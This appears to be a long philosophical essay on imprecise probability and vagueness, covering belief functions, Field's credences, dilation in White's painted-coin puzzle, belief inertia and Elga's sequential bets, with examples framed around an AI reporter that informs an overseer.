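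Credences of this kind are belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed for reasons unrelated to vagueness. *Respecting evidence* (Smith 2022) explains them in terms of weights. An ordinary probability function divides one unit of weight among single outcomes. A belief function may also put weight on a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. The degree of belief in a claim is the total weight on single outcomes in which the claim is true and on groups in which every outcome makes it true.

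For Sam, we put 0.3 on "bald", 0.2 on "not bald" and 0.5 on the pair. The pair isn't wholly inside either claim, so its 0.5 counts towards neither. It does count towards "bald or not bald", which gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.

Field derives the connection in general. For any claims B and C,

Q(B or C) ≥ Q(B) + Q(C) − Q(B and C).

With ordinary probabilities, the two sides are equal. Here the right-hand side is the probability that at least one of the two claims is determinately true. If either claim is determinately true, so is "B or C", so the left-hand side can't be smaller. It can be larger, because "bald or not bald" is determinately true even when neither part is. Shafer based the theory of belief functions on a longer version of the formula that covers any number of claims.

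Field's credence equals the lower probability of the credal set when the precisifications are nested, as the chair's are, but may fall below it otherwise. Suppose that "bald" could refer to the number of hairs or to the area of bare scalp, and that a man is certain to be bald by exactly one of these standards, each equally likely. Both functions in the set assign 0.5 to "He is bald", so its lower probability is 0.5, but Field's credence is 0 because the man is certain to be a borderline case.

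### How to settle a bet on Harry

The usual objection to credences like Field's is that a bookmaker can exploit them. Bruno de Finetti, whose method Mahtani describes, measured a person's credence by asking them to name a price for a bet, then letting the bookmaker decide whether they bought or sold it at that price. Someone who follows Field names a price of £0 for a ticket that pays £1 if Harry is bald, and also for one that pays £1 if he isn't. The bookmaker takes both tickets for nothing. Since Harry is either bald or not, the person seems certain to lose £1.

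One reply is Walley's, that buying and selling prices can differ, so Field's 0 could be just a buying price.

It is also unclear whether either ticket would ever pay. Everybody knows how many hairs Harry has, and neither party can point to a further fact that settles the bet. If a ticket pays only when its claim is determinately true, the person who gave both tickets away loses nothing, and Field's credences are the fair prices. But a bet on a borderline case can be settled in other ways, each with its own fair prices.

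| If the man is borderline | "Sam is bald" and "Sam is not bald" | "Harry is bald" and "Harry is not bald" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ticket pays | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| The seller refunds the price | 0.6 and 0.4 | any prices |
| Each ticket pays half | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The parties use a strict cutoff, on which he is not bald | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| The parties use a loose cutoff, on which he is bald | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 |

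If bets are refunded in borderline cases, only the clear cases affect the prices. The clear cases have a total probability of 0.5, and those in which Sam is bald have a probability of 0.3, so a bet that he is bald is priced at 0.6, and the two prices sum to 1 again. If tickets pay half in borderline cases, the prices match the degree theorist's credences, and if the bettors agree on a cutoff, they match those of one function in the credal set. An epistemicist would add that one of the two tickets on Harry has won, though nobody can tell which. So the betting argument doesn't refute Field, but the reply that bets on borderline cases are void doesn't favour Field's view over the others.

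### One belief function or many probability functions

Smith argues that belief functions represent evidence better than credal sets do, partly because they are simpler. If we have no evidence about how a coin will land, a belief function puts all the weight on the pair "heads or tails", whereas a credal set has to contain every probability function.

Another reason is that some evidence supports a claim without counting against its negation, or the other way round. In one of Smith's examples, a detective hears a woman's voice on a recording, but there is only a 10% chance that the recording comes from the scene of the crime. If it does, a woman did it, and if it doesn't, the detective has learned nothing. A belief function assigns 0.1 to the women and 0.9 to all the suspects together, and the degree of belief that a man did it stays at 0. With a credal set, raising the lower probability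 that a woman did it from 0 to 0.1 also reduces the upper probability that a man did it from 1 to 0.9. Smith thinks this misrepresents the evidence.

Smith also finds a gap in a common argument for credal sets. Even if the evidence is consistent with many probability functions and gives no reason to choose among them, it doesn't follow that we should use them all. A single belief function might describe the person's state just as well. Smith compares this with vagueness, where we could replace a collection of exact interpretations with one inexact interpretation. Smith notes, however, that David Lewis gave a reason for keeping the exact ones. Lewis thought it vague where the outback begins because there are many exact regions and nobody has chosen one of them as what "the outback" refers to. Smith doesn't endorse this argument, but if it is right, it fills the gap for a set with one function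 per precisification, because each function gives the answer for one thing people could mean by "bald".

Belief functions can also fail to distinguish vagueness from ignorance, as the convex hull did for the half-replaced chair. For Harry, all the weight goes on the pair "bald or not bald". Suppose we are certain that a stranger in a hat is either clearly bald or clearly not, but have no evidence about which. Smith's treatment of ignorance puts all the weight on the same pair, so the overseer would get the same report about both men.

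To distinguish Harry from the stranger, Field suggests starting with a set of ordinary probability functions and calculating a separate Q from each. For Harry, every Q gives 0 to "bald" and 0 to "not bald". For the stranger, one Q gives 1 and 0, another 0.5 and 0.5, another 0 and 1, and so on, with each pair summing to 1. Taking only the smallest value for each claim would give 0 and 0 for both men, making the two cases indistinguishable. A simpler solution is to add "borderline" as a third outcome. All the probability then goes to "borderline" for Harry and to "clearly bald or clearly not bald" for the stranger.

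### Whether the word "credence" is vague

Mahtani doubts that we need sets to describe people's beliefs. An analogy is your resting heart rate, the rate at which your heart would beat if you were at rest. You could rest lying down in a cool room or sitting up in a warm one, and the rate would differ slightly. It doesn't follow that you have no resting heart rate, or that it is a set of numbers. Mahtani argues instead that the phrase is vague. On each precisification (each way of making the phrase precise), you have exactly one resting heart rate, but no number is your rate on all of them.

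Mahtani treats "credence" in the same way. Your credence that Mahtani's neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard might be 0.352 on one precisification of "credence" and 0.353 on another. "You have a precise credence" is true on every precisification, so the orthodox theory still holds. Supervaluationism, which we need anyway for words like "bald", accounts for the vagueness.

This approach makes it easy to compare different people's credences. Each precisification gives both your credence and mine, so it settles whose is higher. If we each have our own set of functions, we need an extra rule, such as comparing the ends of the ranges or pairing off the functions.

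The sardine question in Mahtani's example has a definite answer and only the description of the believer's mind is vague, whereas the claim that Harry is bald is itself vague. Mahtani's proposal doesn't settle whether our credence in his baldness should be near 0.5 or near 0, and it can be combined with any theory that gives an ordinary credence. It also matters little to the design of a reporter, because the designers must choose which numbers the system prints, whatever they think "credence" means. The point about comparisons still applies. If two reporters both print "0 and 1" for Harry, an overseer can check whether they agree only if both label their answers with the same cutoffs.

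### Which precisifications belong in the set

We have assumed that Harry is borderline, but "borderline" has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Take a man with far fewer hairs than Harry, whom almost anyone would call bald, and suppose that he is not bald on one precisification with an unusually low cutoff. If that precisification is acceptable, the set gives "He is bald" the values 0 and 1. If it isn't, every function in the set gives it 1.

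This problem is worse than the corresponding one for thin evidence, where doubt about which functions belong in the set might move the lower probability from 0.10 to 0.11. For a borderline case, such doubt moves the lower probability from 1 to 0.

Mahtani explains that a supervaluationist can reply that "acceptable precisification" is vague too, and apply the same theory to it, then to the language used to do so, and so on without end. The account of "bald" remains correct at every stage. Mahtani thinks that a defender of credal sets is worse off, and must either add supervaluationism to a different theory or move on to sets of sets of functions. Adding supervaluationism is easier to justify when the set came from supervaluationism in the first place, but a reporter still has to print a list of definite length.

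In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) treats credal sets as imperfect models. Lyon quotes David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain, which has no exact northern or southern end but is much better described by two latitudes than by one somewhere in the middle. Patrick Maher objected that some beliefs, such as those about intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, have far less definite limits than the lake. Lyon replies that Christensen claimed only that ranges can be accurate, not that they always are. The reply is fair, but it helps little with our nearly bald man, for whom the two candidate reports are "1" and "0 and 1".

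Lyon's own model may help more. In a fuzzy credal set, each function belongs to the set to some degree between 0 and 1. A function that uses the unusually low cutoff might belong to degree 0.1, and functions that use more normal cutoffs to degree 1. An overseer could then see that the man fails to count as bald only on a barely acceptable meaning of the word. Lyon admits that the exact degrees are arbitrary, so this model is falsely exact too. But a small error in a degree does little harm, whereas wrongly including or excluding a function can change the whole report. Lyon does not treat a function's degree as the probability that it is the right one.

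Field's method also allows for higher-order vagueness. If it is not determinate that a man is borderline, our credence that he is borderline also falls below 1. In the extreme case, which Field calls "hopelessly indeterminate", our credence is 0 that he is bald, 0 that he is not bald and 0 that he is borderline. This avoids drawing a false boundary, but an overseer may well take three zeros as a sign that the reporter is malfunctioning.

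### What the reporter should print

Suppose that Harry is also borderline thin, that we know his measurements, and that his being thin has nothing to do with his being bald. The accounts then lead to the following reports.

| | "Harry is bald" | "Harry is bald and thin" | "Sam's brother is bald" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Degrees of truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schiffer | 0.5 (vague) | 0.5 (vague) | 0.5 (standard) |
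| Field | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Credal set | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 on every function |

The most important choice is between the first two accounts and the other three, and in practice it is about whether the reporter may average the answers for the different cutoffs before the overseer sees them. This matters because an overseer who reads only "0.5" can't tell whether it is worth asking Sam's brother to take off his hat. The choice doesn't really depend on whether a hidden cutoff exists. An epistemicist could agree to print the answer for each cutoff while insisting that one of them is correct, and would also agree that counting Harry's hairs again is pointless.

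The second column matters when permission depends on several vague conditions at once. If the overseer's rule is to go ahead whenever the probability is at least 0.4, Harry would pass as "bald and thin" with a reporter built on degrees of truth but not with an epistemicist's reporter.

Field's numbers, with a credence for "borderline" added, are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the question has an answer. But like Lawry's pair, they omit the answer under each meaning of "bald". Suppose a clinic pays for treatment if a man is bald, and counts anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs as bald. Harry qualifies, but nobody could work that out from a credence of 0 that he is bald and 0 that he is not.

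## A coin with hidden faces: dilation and failure to learn

When someone with a credal set learns a fact, the usual rule is to update each probability function separately, so that its new probability for a claim is its old conditional probability for that claim given the fact. Each function then changes as a single rational credence would, but the set as a whole can behave strangely. A person may go from an exact credence to no opinion however an experiment turns out, or may collect evidence for years and stay as undecided as before. Critics of credal sets regard both effects as reasons to return to single numbers. The effects would also surprise an overseer, who will normally expect an answer to become more precise as the reporter learns more.

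### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White published the best-known example in 2010. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* retells it with Jack and Mark. Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Mark has no idea whether some claim p is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack paints the coin so that Mark can't tell which side is heads, writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. He then tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

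If p is true, "p" is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. If p is false, "p" is on the tails side, so it has landed tails. Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so he must have the same credence in both claims. Before the toss, his credence in heads was exactly 0.5, whereas his credal set gave p every value from 0 to 1.

To see which of them changes, take any function in the set and write x for its probability for p. "p" can land face up in two ways:

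- p is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.5x;
- p is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − x).

These add up to 0.5, so the probability of heads given that "p" is up is 0.5x/0.5 = x. If "not p" had landed up, the same calculation would give 1 − x.

| Probability of p | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "p" is up | Heads, if "not p" is up |
|---|---|---|---|
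| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All the functions agree about heads before the toss but disagree afterwards. Since x ranges from 0 to 1, so does Mark's new credence in heads. The same would have happened if "not p" had landed up. His credence in p doesn't change.

White thinks this is absurd, because Mark knows that the coin is fair and has learned nothing that seems to bear on how it landed. Mark's alternative is to keep his credence of 0.5 in heads and adopt the same credence in p. But seeing "p" on top of a coin is no evidence about whether p is true. He would also have to adopt 0.5 if "not p" landed up, so he might as well have had that credence from the start. White concludes that Mark was wrong to start with a range of credences in p. Joyce, who defends credal sets, accepts the widening. Topey quotes him as calling it "entirely unavoidable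 on any view that allows imprecise probabilities".

### When a range widens whatever happens

Statisticians had studied the effect well before White's paper, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic account in 1993. Write L(E) and U(E) for the lower and upper probabilities of a claim E, and L(E | H) and U(E | H) for its lower and upper probabilities once someone has learned H. An observation dilates E if, for every result H that it could have,

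L(E | H) < L(E) ≤ U(E) < U(E | H).

The range widens at both ends whatever the result. For Mark, E is "The coin landed heads", and the inequality is 0 < 0.5 ≤ 0.5 < 1 whichever side is up.

Dilation can't happen if E and H are independent on every function in the set, because then no function's probability for E changes. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, think that critics often overlook this. Dilation requires H to count in favour of E on some functions and against E on others. H counts against E on a function that gives the lowest value, L(E | H), because that value is below L(E) and so below the same function's earlier probability for E. By the same reasoning, H counts in favour of E on a function that gives the highest value. In White's puzzle, "p" facing up counts in favour of heads if x is above 0.5 and against heads if x is below 0.5, and is irrelevant only if x is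 exactly 0.5.

In a simpler example from Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, while the probability that both do could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If we learn that the second toss landed heads, the probability that the first did too is somewhere between 0/0.5 = 0 and 0.5/0.5 = 1. It is 0 if the second toss always comes out opposite to the first, and 1 if it always matches. Few people would call the second toss irrelevant, because it may be excellent evidence about the first, even though we don't know whether it makes heads more or less likely.

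Pedersen and Wheeler also show that dilation depends only on the convex hull of a set (with its boundary included). Leaving out the averages, which helped with the half-replaced chair, therefore does not prevent dilation.

### Whether the inscription is evidence

The inscription can be evidence about how the coin landed even when credences are exact, although many people share White's feeling that the two are unrelated. If Mark were 90% sure of p, seeing "p" should raise his credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9, because he would be fairly sure that he was looking at the side with the true claim. Bradley's encyclopedia entry reports a suggestion by Hart and Titelbaum (2015) that dilation seems strange because learning an "if and only if" claim generally has unintuitive effects. Bradley isn't sure that this explains every case. Walley's two tosses are a reason for doubt, because in that example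 we learn only that a coin landed heads.

Bradley also compares Mark with a group. Ten people with ten different exact credences in p would all give heads 0.5 before the toss and would disagree about heads afterwards, though none had made a mistake. If one person can be divided as a group can, that person's credence in heads may spread for the same reason.

Pedersen and Wheeler take a position between White's and Joyce's. Their version replaces p with the toss of a second coin of unknown bias, the "mystery coin", and the inscription with a truthful announcement that the two coins match or that they differ. They point out that independence means several things for a set of probability functions. On a single function, two claims are independent exactly when learning one does not change the probability of the other. With a set, learning one may leave the range of probabilities for the other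 unchanged even though the two are correlated on some of the functions.

They illustrate this with a fat coin that lands heads 30% of the time, tails 30% and on its edge 40%. Someone tosses it twice, announcing "black" for heads and "white" for tails, but choosing the colour for an edge by an unknown method. Whatever colour is announced for the first toss, the probability of "black" on the second is between 0.3 and 0.7. Yet the two colours are correlated under some of the probability functions, because the unknown method might link them.

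In their terms, dilation is proper if the set correctly represents what the person knows about how the claims are connected, and improper if it doesn't. The dilation in Walley's example is proper. In the mystery coin case, they accept that learning how the fair coin landed should dilate the person's credence that the coins match. But they hold that the announcement "match" is irrelevant to the fair coin, so that a well-built set can leave the credence in heads at 0.5.

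But the coins do match. If the credence that the fair coin landed heads stays at 0.5, the credence that the mystery coin landed heads must become 0.5 too, even though the announcement gave no information about the mystery coin's bias. White thought this sharpening unreasonable. Pedersen and Wheeler also have to build the set one way for learning "match" and another way for learning how the fair coin landed. They offer the model mainly to show that sets are flexible enough to accommodate both intuitions, and less as the right account of the mystery coin.

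They add a betting test, which they credit to Clark Glymour. Each time the coins match, the person guesses which way they landed, winning €1 if right and losing €1 if wrong. If the mystery coin lands heads 30% of the time, 70% of the matches are tails, so someone who always guesses heads loses an average of 40 cents per match. Someone who guesses at random breaks even on average, whatever the bias. A credence of 0.5 is therefore safe to bet on. But random guessing would be just as safe with Walley's two tosses, where Pedersen and Wheeler think the range should widen, so the test is little help in deciding what to believe.

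### Expecting to have no opinion

Topey thinks that White's most compelling argument relies on van Fraassen's reflection principle. According to this principle, your credence in a claim, on the supposition that your later credence in it will be some number, should be that number. The principle has exceptions, such as people who expect to lose information or think badly, but Mark expects only to see a coin land and respond rationally. He knows that his credence in heads will run from 0 to 1 whichever side is up, so it seems that it should already run from 0 to 1. But nobody thinks that painting a fair coin is a reason to give up a credence of 0.5.

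Every function in Mark's set satisfies the principle, and only the range violates it. If x is 0.9, for example, his credence in heads on that function is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1, which average 0.5.

Joyce replies that Mark's final state of mind depends on which side lands up. The two possible states have the same range for heads, but Joyce calls them "complementary" because the functions that made p likely now make heads likely if "p" is up and unlikely if "not p" is up. Bradley adds that some of Mark's opinions were already inexact before the toss. The claim "The coin will land heads with 'p' up" has probability 0.5x, so its range was 0 to 0.5.

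Topey answers that a difference of this kind doesn't normally stop the reflection principle from applying. Suppose Mark drank too much at a party and can't remember who came. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda did, and 0.7 for each of Becky and Carl. A friend promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or the same about Amanda and Carl. On Topey's figures, his credence that Amanda came will then be 0.5 either way. He will connect her with Becky in one case and with Carl in the other, but that is no reason to wait, and he should move to 0.5 now. (If the guests came independently and the friend chooses at random when both statements are true, the figure should be about 0.43, but the point is the same.)

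Topey also asks why it should matter which function makes heads likely, since the functions are a formal model of a much messier mind and have no identity apart from the probabilities they assign. Joyce's reply has an odd consequence too. Once Mark looks at the coin, his view of heads will match his view of p if "p" is up and his view of "not p" if "not p" is up. If these two possible views of heads differ, and looking at the coin doesn't change what he thinks about p, then he must have viewed p and "not p" differently from the start, although he had no evidence either way. Joyce could accept this and say that the two claims have the same range of probabilities but opposite values on each function.

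For exact credences, the reflection principle follows from the laws of probability if the person is certain to update by conditional probability. Those laws concern averages, and every function in Mark's set satisfies them. It is less clear why a range should satisfy them too. Philosophers still debate which version of the principle is right for sets. Molinari's *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* compares two versions and argues for the stronger one for people who are certain to update by conditional probability.

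### Paying not to look

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information is worth having before making a decision. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with this result.

Suppose Mark can buy a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if Jack's coin has landed heads. He is cautious and buys only if the ticket is worth its price on every function. If he doesn't look at the coin, the ticket is worth 50p on all of them, so he buys it and expects to gain 10p. If he looks, it will be worth nearly nothing on some function whichever side is up, so he won't buy. Mark can work this out in advance, so it seems he should be willing to pay Jack up to 10p to keep the coin covered.

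But on any single function, looking never lowers Mark's expected gain. If x is 0.9, "p" is up half the time, and the ticket is then worth 90p, a gain of 50p. The rest of the time it is worth 10p and he can refuse it. His average gain is 25p, compared with 10p if he doesn't look. If x is 0.5, the gain is 10p whether he looks or not. Good's result therefore holds on each function. Mark loses by looking only because his rule requires the purchase to be favourable on every function, so the fault may lie with the rule rather than the set.

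Others would change how people learn. Pedersen and Wheeler mention Henry Kyburg, who avoided dilation by always using the most exact estimate available, and Grünwald and Halpern, who proposed a further principle for deciding whether to update at all. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore changing the update rule and restricting people to credal sets that can't dilate. According to Bradley's entry, they suggest in a separate 2016 paper that Good's result partly survives for sets.

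Either remedy has a drawback in Mark's case. Once he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, a rule that keeps his credence in heads at 0.5 must also give him an exact credence in p that his evidence doesn't support. Restricting the permitted sets would prevent him from having an open mind about p while knowing that the coin was fair and had the true claim on its heads side.

### Two chairs and one toss

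Dilation can also happen when nobody is ignorant of anything important. Suppose someone repaired a chair over many years until none of its original parts were left, and someone else kept the old parts and has now put them back together. "The original chair" could mean either the chair with the original matter or the one that has been in continuous use. Someone tossed a fair coin to decide where to put them. If it landed heads, the chair with the original matter is in room 1 and the other is in room 2. If it landed tails, they are swapped. An overseer who hasn't heard how the coin landed asks, "Is the original in room 1?"

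| Precisification of "the original" | Before learning the toss | After learning heads | After learning tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter: the chair with the original parts | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Use: the chair in continuous use | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower and upper probability | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

These precisifications cross, meaning that each makes the answer yes in a case where the other makes it no. In this example they disagree in every possible case, so the question is certain to be indeterminate. For nested precisifications, the width of the range equals the probability of indeterminacy. Here that probability is 1, but the range has width 0 before the overseer learns the toss.

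The example meets the definition of dilation and has the same structure as the mystery coin. "The coins match" is true if the fair coin and the other coin both landed heads, or if neither did. Similarly, "The original is in room 1" is true if the coin landed heads and matter is what counts, or if it landed tails and use is what counts. Learning how a fair coin landed dilates both claims, and Pedersen and Wheeler accept that dilation in this direction is proper.

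The complaint that evidence has made the overseer's opinion worse has little force here, because the overseer now knows where each chair stands and has nothing else to find out. Before the overseer knew this, the toss made the answer equally uncertain on both precisifications, which hid that the two answers would be opposite whatever the result of the toss.

Joyce's reply about reflection also works better for the chairs than for Mark. After heads, the answer is "yes if you mean the matter, no if you mean the use", and after tails the answer is reversed. An overseer who wanted the chair with the original parts would go to a different room in each case. This answers Topey's question about why it matters which function gives which value. It matters because each function belongs to a meaning that somebody might have in mind.

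The argument about free information depends on what a bet on the original would mean, and once the terms are clear, nobody has a reason to pay to avoid learning the result of the toss. Suppose a ticket costs 40p and pays £1 if the original is in room 1. Before the toss is revealed, the ticket seems to be worth 50p. But if it pays only when the answer is determinately yes, it will never pay, so it is worthless even then. If the parties have agreed that "the original" means the chair with the original parts, only one probability function matters, and the toss is useful information in the ordinary way. A buyer who waits to hear the result will buy after heads and refuse after tails, gaining 30p on average instead of the 10p expected from buying beforehand.

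The two remedies that Bradley and Steele explore don't suit this case either. A reporter that still gave 0.5 after learning the toss would be wrong on both precisifications, because by then the answer on each is yes or no. The reporter's designers could avoid a set that can dilate only by deleting one of the meanings, although people use both.

The example supports keeping the set instead of averaging it. The average is 0.5 both before and after the toss, so an overseer who saw only the average would never discover that the question had two opposite answers. But the example also counts against a simple version of the proposal. A set was attractive partly because it could distinguish a borderline case from a coin under a cup, and here every function gives 0.5, just as for the coin. The set as a whole does contain the difference, because "The coin landed heads and the original is in room 1"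 gets 0.5 on the matter precisification and 0 on the other, but an overseer who asks only about the original won't see it. Bradley similarly concludes from White's coin that a narrow range need not mean there is a lot of evidence.

A designer could deal with this by having the reporter also give the probability that the precisifications disagree, which is 1 here from the start. Lawry's pair of numbers would also work, since they are 0 and 1 both before and after the toss. Labels alone are not enough, because "0.5 if you mean the matter, 0.5 if you mean the use" looks like agreement.

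The uncertainty can also spread in the other direction. Suppose a guard who has seen both rooms says that the original is in room 1, and the reporter treats this vague sentence as certain. The probability of heads then becomes 1 on the matter precisification and 0 on the other. How the coin landed is a determinate question, but its answer now looks just like the answer to an indeterminate one. The reporter can avoid this by updating on the fact that the guard uttered those words. If 70% of guards use "the original" for the chair with the original parts, and the rest use it for the other chair, the probability of heads is 0.7 on every function. Averaging over meanings is harmless here because what this guard meant is a matter of fact.

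### Evidence that never narrows the range

The other strange effect, which philosophers call belief inertia, is that a range can stay as wide as possible however much evidence comes in. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, is true. Write h for a function's initial probability for H₁, and p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of some evidence under the two hypotheses. The function's new probability for H₁ is

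p₁h / (p₁h + p₂(1 − h)).

If the evidence is possible under both hypotheses, the posterior probability of H₁ rises continuously from 0 to 1 as its prior probability, h, rises from 0 to 1. A set that gave H₁ every probability from 0 to 1 will therefore still do so afterwards.

Leaving out the functions that are certain from the start doesn't solve the problem. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a coin's bias by a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, that act like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses. After k heads in n new tosses, the probability that the next toss will land heads is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Here are three members of the set of all Beta distributions, before and after 90 heads in 100 tosses.

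| a and b | Heads on the next toss, before | Heads on the next toss, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 and 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9989 |

A large enough b would keep the first value as close to 0 as we like, and a large enough a would keep the last value as close to 1 as we like. So the range is still 0 to 1, and it would be the same even after a million tosses.

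For a coin this is clearly a defect, because someone who has seen 90 heads in 100 tosses should expect another head. Bradley reports that Walley was not worried. He thought the vacuous set was a trivial model of a trivial state of mind, and noted that sets that are only close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if we keep only the distributions with a + b = 2, the probability of heads on the first toss can still be anything between 0 and 1, but after 90 heads in 100 tosses it is between 90/102 and 92/102, or about 0.88 and 0.90. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete openness is never a legitimate state of belief.

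Another solution is to drop the functions that predicted the evidence worst. The function with a = 10,000 and b = 1, for example, assigned the observed sequence a probability more than a billion billion times smaller than a function centred on 90% heads did. Bradley's *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* (2022) shows that a small change to the update rule can restore learning, though the changed rule satisfies only a weaker standard of coherence.

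When a question has no determinate answer, a range that doesn't narrow may be right. If we know that someone has replaced half of a chair's parts, "It is the same chair" has the values 0 and 1, and weighing the parts or reading the carpenter's diary shouldn't change them. A reporter that narrowed its range in response to such facts would be inventing an answer that the concept doesn't determine.

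Dropping the functions that predicted badly could then do harm. Suppose 100 visitors learn that the coin landed heads, and 90 of them say that the original is in room 1. If the reporter treats them as independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time, their answers are far more probable on the matter precisification, and the reporter will drop the other one. But the reporter has learned only that most of the visitors use "the original" for the chair with the original parts, not any further fact about the chairs. That usage may be a good reason to revise the list of acceptable precisifications, especially if nobody uses the term in the other way.

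An overseer could tell from the individual functions whether a range is stuck because of ignorance or vagueness. Ignorance is the cause in the table of Beta distributions, where every function moves towards 0.9 even though the range stays the same, while no function moves in the vague case of the half-replaced chair.

Ignorance and vagueness can also occur together, and then ordinary learning may widen the range. Suppose a machine with an unknown bias selects every morning which of the two chairs goes in room 1, and the reporter starts with a = b = 1. The answer to "Will the original be in room 1 tomorrow?" is 0.5 on both precisifications. After 100 mornings, on 90 of which the chair with the original parts was in room 1, the answer is 0.89 on the matter precisification and 0.11 on the other. The reporter has learned much about the machine, but the width of its range has grown from 0 to 0.78.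 If designers rewarded this reporter for narrowing its range as data came in, they would teach it to ignore either the machine's record or one of the meanings.

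## Two bets offered in turn: rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

Mark had a reason to pay Jack to keep the coin covered only because he refused any bet that was bad according to even one function in his credal set. With a bolder rule, he would have wanted to see the coin. So before blaming credal sets for bad decisions, we need to know which rule people should use with them.

With a single probability function, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With a set of functions, an option can have a different expected value on each one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for this situation is acceptable and concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences.

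### Elga's bets

Elga offers you two bets on a claim H, such as "It will rain tomorrow".

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You decide about A first and about B immediately afterwards. You know from the start that both offers are coming and that your opinion about H won't change in between. You care only about money, and every dollar matters equally to you. One bet will win and the other will lose, so taking both gains you $5 for certain, while refusing both gets you nothing. Elga thinks refusing both would plainly be irrational. Taking only one can be sensible, because someone who is nearly sure of H expects more from B alone than from the pair.

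If H has probability x, the expected value of A is 15(1 − x) − 10x = 15 − 25x, and that of B is 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10. Someone with an exact credence should therefore take A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so such a person never refuses both bets.

Suppose your credal set gives H every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value is $12.50 at 0.1 and −$5 at 0.8, while bet B's is −$7.50 at 0.1 and $10 at 0.8. The same problem can arise with a narrower range. If the range were 0.45 to 0.55, both of Elga's bets would be favourable throughout, but with a similar pair that each win $13 or lose $12, one would be favourable only below 0.52 and the other only above 0.48.

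### Six rules

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler defines five of the main rules for choosing with a credal set. The third, the Hurwicz rule, is a mixture of the first two.

- Maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- Maximax: choose the option whose highest expected value is highest.
- Hurwicz: give each option a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values, and choose the option with the highest average. The weight on the lowest value, w, measures the chooser's pessimism.
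- Interval dominance: an option is permissible unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.
- Maximality, which is associated with Walley: an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function.
- E-admissibility, Levi's rule: an option is permissible if it is best, or ties for best, on at least one function.

Refusing a bet is worth $0 on every function. If we judge each bet by itself, the rules give these results.

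| Rule | Bet A | Bet B | Refusing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | refuse (−5 is below 0) | refuse (−7.50 is below 0) | required |
| Maximax | take (12.50 is above 0) | take (10 is above 0) | forbidden |
| Hurwicz | take if w is below 5/7 | take if w is below 4/7 | required if w is above 5/7, forbidden if it is below |
| Interval dominance | take or refuse | take or refuse | allowed |
| Maximality | take or refuse | take or refuse | allowed |
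| E-admissibility | take or refuse | take or refuse | allowed |

The last three rules agree here but not everywhere. Interval dominance, which researchers also use inside language models to decide when to withhold an answer, is the most permissive. It would let you pay a $1 fee for bet A when you could have A for free, because the two ranges of expected values overlap. Maximality forbids this, since the free bet is better on every function. Maximality and E-admissibility differ when you can choose only one of A, B and a certain $2. On every function, either A or B is worth at least $2.50, so the $2 is never best and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, because neither A nor B is better than the $2 on every function.

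If Elga offered all four packages at once (both bets, A only, B only, or neither), all six rules would forbid "neither", because "both" is worth exactly $5 on every function. The difficulty arises only because you have to decide on the bets one at a time.

### Elga's case against every rule

A rule that allows you to refuse both bets is too permissive for Elga. A rule can avoid this by making you act as though you had an exact credence. The midpoint rule, for example, would have you bet as if the probability of H were 0.45, which makes A worth $3.75 and B worth $1.25, so you take both. But you must then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, just as someone with a credence of exactly 0.45 would. Elga asks how evidence too thin to support that credence could support that price.

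Elga considers three rules between these extremes. On the first, acting narrows your credal set. When you refuse A, you drop the functions on which refusing it was a mistake. That leaves a range from 0.6 to 0.8, so you then take B. Elga objects that your opinion about H shouldn't change when you have learned nothing about H. If you could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho is no reason to become more confident of rain.

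On the second rule, refusing A means forming a plan that commits you to taking B. On the third, a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Elga adapts this from several philosophers, including Weatherson in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*.

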